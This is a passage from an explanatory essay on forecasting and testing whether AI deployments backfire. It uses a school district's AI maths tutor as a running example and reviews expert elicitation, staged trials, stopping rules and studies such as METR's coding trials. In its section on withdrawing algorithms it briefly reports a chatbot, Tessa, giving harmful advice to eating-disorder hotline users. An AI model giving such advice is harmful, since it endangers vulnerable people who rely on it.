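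The district could also ask experienced maths teachers how much pupils will copy answers, which is one step in its dark logic model. By the district's rough calculation, the tutor backfires if pupils spend more than about 42 percent of their time with it copying. The teachers may have little idea how an AI tutor affects test scores, but they have watched many children try to avoid work, so they are likely to estimate copying better than the final result.

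### Pooling the answers

Suppose three experts answer the first question with 10, 20 and 60 districts out of 100, or probabilities of 10, 20 and 60 percent. The mean is 30 percent and the median is 20 percent. A third method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three experts' odds are 1/9, 1/4 and 3/2. To find their geometric mean, we multiply them and take the cube root:

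∛(1/9 × 1/4 × 3/2) ≈ 0.347

Converting back to a probability gives 0.347 ÷ 1.347, or about 26 percent.

The methods differ most when somebody is nearly certain. Suppose the most optimistic expert lowers her answer from 10 percent to 0.1 percent:

| Pooling rule | 10%, 20%, 60% | 0.1%, 20%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 27% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 26% | 7% |

The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to an expert who is nearly certain. This is an advantage if she has seen decisive evidence, but if she is merely overconfident, her answer can almost entirely outweigh the other two. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities makes more sense if one of the experts is right and we have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean, using the example of two experts who give 1 and 10 percent. Their arithmetic mean is 5.5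 percent, and their geometric mean of odds corresponds to about 3.2 percent. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which limits the influence of a wild guess but also of a well-informed warning.

For the AI tutor, the mean seems the safest default, because nobody has enough evidence to justify a probability of 0.1 percent. The district should choose its rule before it sees the answers, because otherwise an administrator could pick whichever rule gives the decision they want. For example, if the district had decided to cancel the purchase at a 25 percent risk of backfire, it would cancel under the mean or the geometric mean of odds but go ahead under the median.

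Pooling ranges needs even more care. If one expert expects the tutor to change scores by −4 to 0 points and another expects 4 to 8, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 0 to 4, which both consider unlikely. IDEA studies usually average the ends because it is simple. Colson and Cooke found that ranges pooled this way had accuracy scores below 0.05 in 18 of their 33 studies. Averaging the experts' whole probability distributions preserved both possibilities, and the accuracy scores never fell below 0.04.

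A single figure doesn't show how much the experts disagree, so the district should look at each expert's answer too. The expert who said 60 percent may have watched pupils in another district copy answers all year. If so, her reason is more useful than any of the averages.

### Shared blind spots and chosen panels

All three pooling rules give a figure between the lowest answer and the highest, so none of them can correct a mistake that everyone makes. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists took part in a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several standard tests, and the superforecasters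 did so by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts can also be too optimistic about AI, as they were when forecasting the results of a trial of AI coding tools by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

A larger panel of similar people doesn't help much. Suppose each expert's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of ten experts is typically off by about 6 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 15 points. Even a hundred experts would reduce that only to about 14. The district would gain more from a few people who make different mistakes.

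The choice of panel can also determine the result. In the study of flame retardants, the organisers thought the combination and type of experts had almost certainly affected the outcome. A vendor that picked three educational technology enthusiasts could follow every step of IDEA and still get a reassuring estimate.

Defenders of elicitation reply that organisers should recruit for diversity and publish how they did it. Hemming and colleagues advise recruiting people who differ in age, background, education and specialism, and their main requirement is that participants understand the questions. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), a later study, found that pooled judgements from diverse participants almost always beat individual judgements.

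By that standard, the people a deployment affects belong on the panel. They often know things that specialists don't, such as how pupils behave when no teacher is watching. Saeri and colleagues' experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but only people with professional experience or several publications in the field could join the panel. For the tutor, the district could recruit four maths teachers, two parents, two older pupils who have used similar software, two researchers who study AI in schools and two people who know how such products work. It may struggle to find anyone who knows both teaching and AI well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shortage in other fields, based on a workshop with 22 experts.

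Because experts are scarce and expensive, some researchers use language models in their place. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests this for risk estimates, and mentions an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but had a positive bias. Ten copies of one model are likely to share most of their errors, so their agreement would be weak evidence. The copies could still help the district check its questions for ambiguity before people spend time answering them.

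A more basic worry is that predictive expertise may not exist. Colson and Cooke warn of this for outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour, and most of the causes of backfire involve people changing their behaviour. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. In such cases, a careful procedure can make experts' guesses look more reliable than they are.

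Test questions are the best answer to this, because they can show that a panel's judgments are not worth using. In about a fifth of the 33 studies, no expert scored above 0.05 for accuracy. The district could ask the vendor for unpublished records from other schools and test the panel on them. It could ask the experts, for example, what share of pupils still used the tutor in March, or how often pupils asked for an answer before trying the problem. Suppose the results gave two thirds of the weight to the expert who said 60 percent, the rest to the one who said 20 percent, and none to the one who said 10 percent. The pooled probability of a backfire would rise from 30 to about 47 percent. If all three experts did badly, the district would have no reason to trust the pooled figures and would do better to spend the money on trying the tutor in a few classrooms.

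## The case for deploying in stages and measuring

The district could spend a year studying old cases, listing causes, writing scenarios and questioning experts, and still not know how the tutor will affect its pupils' scores. People who favour staged deployment think the social effects of a new system are usually too hard to foresee, so they want a deployer to give it to a few people first, compare them with similar people who don't have it, and keep the ability to withdraw it.

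David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

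The district faces the same dilemma with the tutor, on a smaller scale. In the first month it could easily cancel the tutor, but would have no results to judge it by. Three years later the district might have results, but teachers would have built their lessons around the tutor and the homework club might have closed. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, and a staged release is one way to do that.

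### How often good ideas make things worse

Software companies have tested their predictions more often than almost anyone, because they can show two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and compare what the visitors do. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009) report in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* that about a third of the ideas they tested improved the measure they were designed to improve, a third made no significant difference, and a third made it worse. The ideas in the last group backfired in the strict sense, and all of them had passed the company's internal reviews. The estimate is rough. If it rests on the 54 experiments the team's platform had run by then, the true share of backfires could be anywhere from about 21 to 46 percent.

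One of the failures was a plan to add three shopping offers to the home page of MSN, Microsoft's web portal. The marketing team expected tens of thousands of dollars a day in extra revenue. Microsoft showed the offers to 5 percent of American visitors for 12 days, and clicks on the page fell by 0.35 percent. The lost clicks were worth more than the expected revenue, so the company dropped the idea. Nobody would have noticed so small a fall without a comparison group.

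The team also invited colleagues to predict the results of eight experiments, each with three possible outcomes. More than 200 people tried, and on average they got 2.3 right, fewer than the 2.7 expected from random guessing.

Microsoft's one-in-three rate of backfiring can't be applied directly to an AI tutor. A website with millions of visitors can detect tiny losses, so Microsoft's third probably includes many that a school could never measure. Most of the changes were also minor, and the experiments lasted days or weeks, whereas a tutor could alter a whole year of lessons. The rate depends on the product too. Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reports that ideas succeed less often in a search engine that engineers have already refined for years. Teams may also choose to test the ideas they are least sure about, although Kohavi and colleagues doubt that this explains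 much, because Amazon commonly tested every new feature and fewer than half succeeded.

A team's confidence in its own product is still weak evidence that the product works. Testing is also useful even when most ideas fail. Suppose a company has nine ideas, of which three would add 2 points to some measure, three would do nothing and three would subtract 2 points. Launching all nine would produce no net gain, but testing them and keeping only the three that help would gain 6 points.

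The district can't get a better base rate from published summaries of research on AI in education. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pool the results of other studies. All 39 reached favourable conclusions, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

### What to randomise

The easiest test, comparing results before and after a launch, can mislead because other things change in the meantime. In one of Microsoft's experiments, a new design for a property website did about 2 percent better than the old one in each of two weeks. If the company had used the old design in the first week and the new one in the second, the new design would have appeared to do 11 percent better. Running a comparison group at the same time removes most of this error, and assigning people by lottery prevents the keener or more able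 from clustering in one group.

The lottery can assign individual people, whole sites or start dates. Assigning individuals gives the most precise result for a given number of people, but it works badly if they influence one another, for example when pupils with the tutor share its answers with classmates who don't have it.

Assigning whole schools avoids much of this sharing, but the district learns less from each pupil, because pupils in the same school have a lot in common. If *n* pupils attend schools of *m* pupils each, and a share ρ of all the variation in scores is between schools, then

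effective number of pupils = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose the district has 4,800 pupils in 12 middle schools of 400, and a tenth of the variation is between schools. A lottery among schools would be about as informative as a lottery among 117 individual pupils. If the district instead draws lots among its 48 maths teachers, who teach 100 pupils each, and a tenth of the variation is between teachers, the lottery would be about as informative as one among 440 individual pupils.

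When a lottery sets the start dates, everyone gets the system eventually, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. This suits a school district that can't train all its teachers at once, and a school is more likely to accept a late start than no access at all. The comparison ends when the last group starts, though, so it can't reveal effects that take longer to appear.

Some trials switch a system on and off for the same people. This works for effects that end when the system is switched off, but it can mislead if the system changes how people behave during the periods when it is off.

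### Measuring after the AI is gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of an AI maths tutor based on GPT-4. "GPT Base" worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" had instructions to give hints and withhold answers, along with guidance from teachers. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with one of the tutors and others without AI, and all later took a test without AI.

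During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the later test, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the pupils who never had AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as them, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. If the aim was to teach maths, GPT Base backfired and GPT Tutor didn't help, but a school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both successful.

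Bastani and colleagues found that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch", which fits the district's worry about copied answers. But four sessions at one school can't show how a year with a newer tutor would affect pupils, especially once teachers have adapted.

More recent studies have produced mixed results. In a November 2026 review for Stanford's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe several that bear on the Turkish result, though none repeats the trial exactly. Rismanchian and colleagues examined an American maths platform on which some problems were easy to paste into a chatbot and others, based on graphs, were not. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent relatively less time practising the easily pasted problems and did relatively worse on them in supervised tests. This supports the idea that copying harms learning.

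Two other studies had contrary results. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, and those with AI knew more about it both immediately afterward and a week later. Cao and colleagues found that students learned more from a chatbot that gave the answer and an explanation at once than from one that started with hints. This finding is hard to reconcile with the simple lesson that a good tutor withholds answers. Adults studying something new for an hour may make better use of an explanation than teenagers who want to finish an exercise, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the difference.

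The study closest to the district's plan is by Oreopoulos and colleagues, who added an AI tutor to a maths platform for American middle schools. Only pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on improved significantly on the material they had practised. On a later test, pupils showed no significant improvement overall.

Walker and colleagues advise schools to evaluate each tool in their own setting and against its intended goal. They also want researchers to measure learning after students lose access to the tool, because gains often disappear then and sometimes reverse. The OECD's 2026 *Digital Education Outlook* gives the same reason for this later measurement, according to *AI is in nearly every classroom*.

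### The endoscopists

Doctors may be affected in a similar way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

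The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 patients to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result.

The clinics were taking part in a randomised trial that used AI on some days and not on others. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3 percent of patients with AI and 22.4 percent without it. Comparing only the two later rates would suggest that AI helped, even though both were lower than the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group were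 already used to having it.

The AI backfired if the clinics wanted to find more adenomas overall and if it caused the decline. It is doubtful that the AI was the cause, because this part of the study is a before-and-after comparison and other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The patients were also slightly younger, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

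Three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. If the AI did cause the decline, a lapse in attention is perhaps more likely and might be easier to reverse. Choosing each clinic's start date by lottery could separate either effect of the AI from the effect of a busy winter, because clinics still waiting for the AI would have had the same winter.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

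A trial protects people only if somebody acts on the results. Kohavi and colleagues observe that it is easier to declare success when a feature launches than when customers like it, and that a team is unlikely to notice a 3 percent drop and remove a feature it was proud to release. Even large failures can go uncorrected for months. When Microsoft's Office Online replaced a yes-or-no rating with five stars, it lost more than 80 percent of its responses, and the company took eight months to detect the problem, analyse it and replace the new rating.

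A stopping rule written before the trial commits the deployer to a response. It should specify the measure, the dates for checking it, the result that ends the trial, and who makes the decision. Without fixed dates, an anxious administrator might check every week and stop the trial after one unlucky week. If an AI tutor has no effect and the district tests for an effect five times at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14 percent. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at the early checks.

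Stopping a deployment doesn't require the same standard of proof as expanding it. A school district can reasonably stop paying for an AI tutor because the benefits haven't appeared, even though a researcher should have strong evidence before publishing that the tutor harms learning.

### What withdrawal takes

Withdrawing a deployed system is often much harder than a stopping rule implies. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in fields such as policing, hiring and healthcare. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using the other 16.

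The researchers identified six phases, which can overlap or repeat. People discover the algorithm or its harms, gather evidence, publicise it, and argue with the owner, who eventually decides whether to repair or abandon the system. The last phase is the aftermath. Even discovery can take a long time. Pittsburgh tested a crime-prediction program for more than a year before the public learned it existed.

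Owners chose to drop most of the abandoned systems, sometimes quickly. Two weeks after a critical news story, Oregon's human services department ended a four-year pilot of a tool for screening child-welfare calls. Ending a system through courts or regulators took far longer, often years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement.

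Algorithms were hardest to remove when other work depended on them. A stand-alone chatbot was fairly easy to switch off, but when courts struck down systems that allocated care, officials had to quickly create a new process and train people to assess patients. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise owners to budget for a back-up from the start. The American National Eating Disorders Association had dismissed its hotline staff shortly before activists showed that its chatbot, Tessa, gave harmful advice, so it had no hotline to fall back on when it turned the chatbot off.

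Shutting down a system rarely repairs the harm it has done. In most cases the owners didn't revisit earlier decisions, so rejected job applicants, for example, weren't reconsidered. Britain's exam boards were an exception. After protests, they replaced all the A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments.

The researchers chose well-documented cases in which someone had campaigned, so 24 in 40 isn't an estimate of how often harmful systems end. A backfire that few people notice may never attract a campaign, so the district can't count on outsiders to start the process.

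### What a pilot can miss

Critics of staged deployment point out that a pilot may end before some of the worst effects appear. The March 2026 edition of the AI Hub for Education review notes that some studies of AI in education consist of a single 20-minute experiment, and the November edition found no evidence on whether gains last over the long term. A deployer can keep a small comparison group for several years, but that gets harder to justify if the early results are good. The vendor may also replace the product during that time. The Turkish pupils used GPT-4 in 2023, and their results appeared in a journal in 2025, after several newer generations of models had come out. A long trial may still show how pupils and teachers behave, which probably changes less than the software.

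A pilot is also poor at detecting rare harms. If 1,200 pupils use the tutor for a year without a serious incident, such as a dangerous reply to a child in distress, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 400. At that rate, there would be 12 incidents a year once all 4,800 pupils had the tutor. A deployer can keep counting incidents after the full release and compare them with a limit it set beforehand. But if a single incident would be catastrophic or irreversible, that monitoring offers little protection, and a successful pilot is not enough to justify a launch.

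Effects on society as a whole are even harder to measure. If a few job applicants use AI to write better applications, they may get more interviews, but if everyone does, employers may stop reading applications closely. A trial with a few hundred applicants would measure only the first effect. Researchers can sometimes assign whole towns or regions to use an AI system or go without it, but there are fewer of these to compare, and they share national markets. Researchers can't run a trial to test whether more efficient AI raises global energy use, because there is only one world economy. In these cases deployers have to rely more on causal reasoning and expert judgement.

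The people in a pilot also bear its risks, sometimes without having agreed to them. In the Polish trial, an ethics committee waived the requirement for patient consent because the AI was a routinely approved device and examinations with and without it were both normal care. The pupils who did worse after using GPT Base lost some learning for the benefit of those who came later.

Supporters of pilots answer that a full launch exposes more people to the same risk and teaches nobody anything. This argument is convincing if the district would otherwise give the tutor to every school, but less so if it would otherwise buy nothing, because then the pilot creates the risk. Either way, the deployer can limit the harm by asking permission, keeping the pilot small and setting aside money to help anyone who falls behind.

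### A staged release of the AI tutor

The district starts in spring 2027 with four volunteer teachers and six weeks of lessons. It checks how often pupils copy answers, how many alerts teachers receive and whether the Spanish version uses the methods taught in class. It doesn't try to measure scores yet. If copying takes up more than 40 percent of tutor time, the district delays the trial until the vendor changes the tutor.

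In September, the district randomly picks one of the four maths teachers in each school. Those 12 teachers get the tutor for their 1,200 pupils, and the other 36 teach as before. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a tenth of the variation is between teachers, and last year's scores account for 70 percent of the variation. The district could then estimate the tutor's effect to within about 2.4 points. Giving the tutor to half the teachers would narrow that only to about 2 points and would expose twice as many pupils to a possible loss.

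The comparison includes every pupil of the 12 teachers, even those who never open the tutor, because regular users may be keener than average. Many pupils in the other classes will use AI anyway. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, cite a 2025 survey in which 54 percent of American middle and high school students said they had used it for school. The trial is still valid, because those pupils would also have used AI if the district had bought nothing. But the district should survey both groups about their use of other AI tools, since a tutor that adds little to free chatbots isn't worth paying for.

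All pupils take a test without AI in January and the year-end test in May. The district publishes its rules before the lottery:

| Date | Estimated effect of the tutor | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | A loss of 3 points or more | Withdraw it immediately |
| May 2028 | Any loss | Withdraw it |
| May 2028 | A gain of up to 2.4 points | Keep it with the same 12 teachers for another year |
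| May 2028 | A gain of more than 2.4 points | Extend it to 18 more teachers, again by lot |

The January rule is meant to catch large losses. If the January test is as precise as the one in May, the rule would have about a 95 percent chance of catching a true loss of 5 points, and a less than 1 percent chance of stopping a tutor that had no effect.

Under the May rule, the district withdraws the tutor if it measures any loss, even one that isn't statistically significant. If the tutor really lowers scores by 1.5 points, the district has about an 89 percent chance of measuring a loss and withdrawing it. Requiring significance at the 5 percent level would reduce that chance to about 24 percent. The district would also have about a 5 percent chance of withdrawing a tutor that really raises scores by 2 points, which seems acceptable because it can buy the product again later.

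The district has to be able to withdraw the tutor. Under the contract, it pays for 1,200 pupils at first and can cancel after either test, and the vendor must announce any major change to the tutor during the year. The district also keeps the homework club open and the printed exercises in stock. If it withdraws the tutor, teachers review any decision to move a pupil to a lower set based on the tutor's ratings, and pupils who fell behind get extra lessons. The school board makes the decisions in January and May, because the administrator who chose the tutor would find it hardest to admit that it hadn't worked.

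## How well backfires have been predicted

Of the five approaches the district tried on paper, researchers have tested experts' forecasts far more than the others, but they have mostly asked experts to predict the results of experiments, and seldom backfires. Two well-documented errors went in opposite directions. In one, AI tools slowed people down when both the users and outside experts had expected the tools to save a lot of time. In the other, researchers and journalists worried for years about a reversal that turned out to be very rare.

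### The METR coding trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 software developers, who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

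The developers in METR's study expected AI to cut their task time by 24 percent, but it increased it by 19 percent. If the purpose of the tools was to save time, they backfired, with a rebound ratio of 1 + 19/24, or 1.79. METR had also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. Both groups had a detailed description of the study and would earn more for an accurate answer, but the economists forecast an average saving of 39 percent and the machine-learning experts 38 percent.

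Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, so a company that relied on their reports would have wrongly concluded that AI had helped. Their forecasts about whether AI would help were also wrong, although they could tell which tasks would take longer. Their time forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that it could add little. The projects were also very large, the AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of them, and its code was so unreliable that developers accepted less than 44 percent of it. All five could have gone into a dark logic model beforehand. But the outside experts had been told about the projects and still expected AI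 to save a lot of time, so a list of causes might not have changed their minds.

The trial had only sixteen developers, and a similar trial with other people and projects might have had a different result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis that allows for this, estimates a 66 to 79 percent probability that AI slowed developers down on average, depending on how much it assumes such trials vary. The experts mispredicted this trial, but they may have been less wrong about coding tools in general.

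### How long the slowdown lasted

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026). The trial collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. A minus sign in the table means developers were faster with AI.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
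| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, but METR was mainly concerned about which developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken.

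The missing people and tasks were probably those AI helped most, so METR thinks the true saving is likely larger than its estimates. The reanalysis in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers some support for this. It estimates a speed-up of 6 percent overall but 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Its later work also suggests an increase but doesn't establish its size. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR is wary of self-reported speedups, partly because developers in its first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that error, reported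 smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group surveyed.

In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which everyone worked on the same programming problem. People using the newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to do so, but the pilot therefore can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

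That month METR also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (as summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

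The experts missed a reversal, and anyone who then treated the reversal as permanent probably made a mistake too. A company that banned AI coding tools in July 2025 because of the first trial would have acted on the best evidence available, but might well have been losing time by the following February. A prediction of backfire needs to specify a date and a version of the product. It also helps to know the cause, since a pupil's wish to finish her homework quickly will probably outlast the problem of unreliable code, which shrinks as models improve.

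The choice of outcome also matters. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which developers using AI wrote much more code, but the amount of new software they released didn't increase as much.

### The backfire effect in fact-checking

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. Students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some of the articles included a correction. In two of five experiments, the correction made the claim more believable to the students most inclined to accept it. In the best-known example, conservatives became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it hadn't. This "backfire effect" fits the strict definition, because fact-checkers want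 to reduce false beliefs.

The other three experiments showed no such effect, and Nyhan and Reifler wrote only that corrections "can sometimes" increase misperceptions. Journalists and other researchers often took the study to mean that corrections generally fail. *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) describes how these interpretations went beyond the findings.

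Larger tests rarely found that corrections backfired. Poynter (2016) reported that Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter had shown 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics and seen a backfire on only one, Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Their full set of experiments covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people. They deliberately chose divisive issues on which a backfire seemed likely, but concluded that none of the corrections could reliably produce one. Nyhan now calls such effects "extremely rare in practice".

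A related theory held that a correction can spread a myth by repeating it. Communicators were advised not to repeat false claims, but according to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration was an unpublished study of a leaflet about flu vaccine. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failed attempt to replicate a later experiment that had seemed to show the same effect. The new study asked several questions about each belief instead of one, because answers to a single question are often unreliable and earlier work had linked them to apparent backfires. A noisy measure will sometimes move in the wrong direction by chance, and surprising results attract more attention.

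Fact-checkers who held back because of this false alarm gave up a modest but real benefit. Corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but the improvement often fades within weeks, while politicians keep repeating the original claim. The usual problem with fact-checking is therefore small, short-lived benefits rather than backfire, which fits Hirschman's view of perverse effects.

### How well experts forecast experiments

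Researchers now routinely collect forecasts before they release an experiment's results, so they can measure how often experts are wrong instead of relying on two famous errors. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger, but forecasters overestimated their size. Academics were more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

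Correcting for this optimism makes a backfire look more likely, but doesn't necessarily make it the best guess. Suppose a panel expects the AI tutor to raise scores by 6 points, and its uncertainty has a standard deviation of 4 points. The chance of a loss is then about 7 percent. If panels like this one typically expect twice the real gain, the district should halve the forecast to 3 points, which raises the chance of a loss to about 23 percent. The best guess is still a gain, because halving a forecast doesn't change its sign. To predict a loss, the panel needs a specific reason to expect one.

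Experts can also get levels roughly right and directions wrong. In one experiment, researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and recorded how many people tried to return them. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, compare the results with economists' predictions:

| Money in the wallet | Predicted return rate | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
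| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists were exactly right about the fullest wallets, but they expected people to be slightly less honest when a wallet held more money, and people were more honest. Evans and colleagues gathered 104 papers that contain such forecasts. When forecasters had to pick the better of two policies, some ways of combining their answers beat random guessing, but the team describes performance on certain tasks as only weak to moderate.

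Experts don't always predict better than non-experts or simple models. DellaVigna and Pope found that experts as a group forecast results more accurately than non-experts but were no better at ranking treatments from least to most effective. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) bases the conclusion in its title on five studies. New evidence may not correct forecasts either. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters stayed too optimistic even after learning that a pilot had found no effect, and self-declared experts were especially hard to persuade. This resistance to evidence is another reason to set a stopping rule in advance.

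A recent test of forecasts about AI had a similar result. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

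| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, so AI neither clearly helped nor clearly hindered. Superforecasters came closest to predicting both success rates, and virologists were furthest off. But superforecasters and virologists were similarly wrong about the effect of AI, with gaps of 8 and 10 points between their median forecasts for the two groups. Forecasting skill seems to have helped more with predicting how hard the tasks were than with predicting what AI would add.

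These forecasters expected too much from AI, whereas forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on standard AI tests. The two errors are compatible because a model can do very well on a test while its users gain little. A planner who predicts a deployment's effects from test scores will tend to miss this.

AI models can also make forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4's predictions for survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the results and were at least as accurate as people's. Correlations were low for field experiments, which are much closer to a real deployment. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may well do better.

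### Hits, false alarms and calibration

We need two figures to judge a method of predicting backfires. The hit rate is the share of actual backfires that it flags in advance, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other deployments that it flags. Neither is enough alone, because a critic can get a perfect hit rate by predicting that every deployment will backfire, and a vendor can avoid false alarms by predicting that none will.

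Suppose 10 of 100 deployments backfire, and a method flags 70 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest.

| | Backfired | Didn't backfire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 63 | 66 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The method flags 34 deployments, of which 7 backfire (about 21 percent). False alarms outnumber hits because deployments that don't backfire are nine times as common as those that do. If a third of all deployments backfired, as in Microsoft's online experiments, about 54 percent of those flagged by the same method would backfire. If 1 percent of all deployments backfired, about 2 percent of those flagged would.

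The usefulness of such a method depends on what people do with the deployments it flags. Cancelling all 34 would prevent 7 backfires but also block 27 deployments that would have done no harm. That is worthwhile only if the average backfire does more than 3.9 times as much harm as the average harmless deployment does good. Running a small trial of each flagged deployment is easier to justify, because 34 trials would cover 7 of the 10 backfires, while testing every deployment would take 100 trials.

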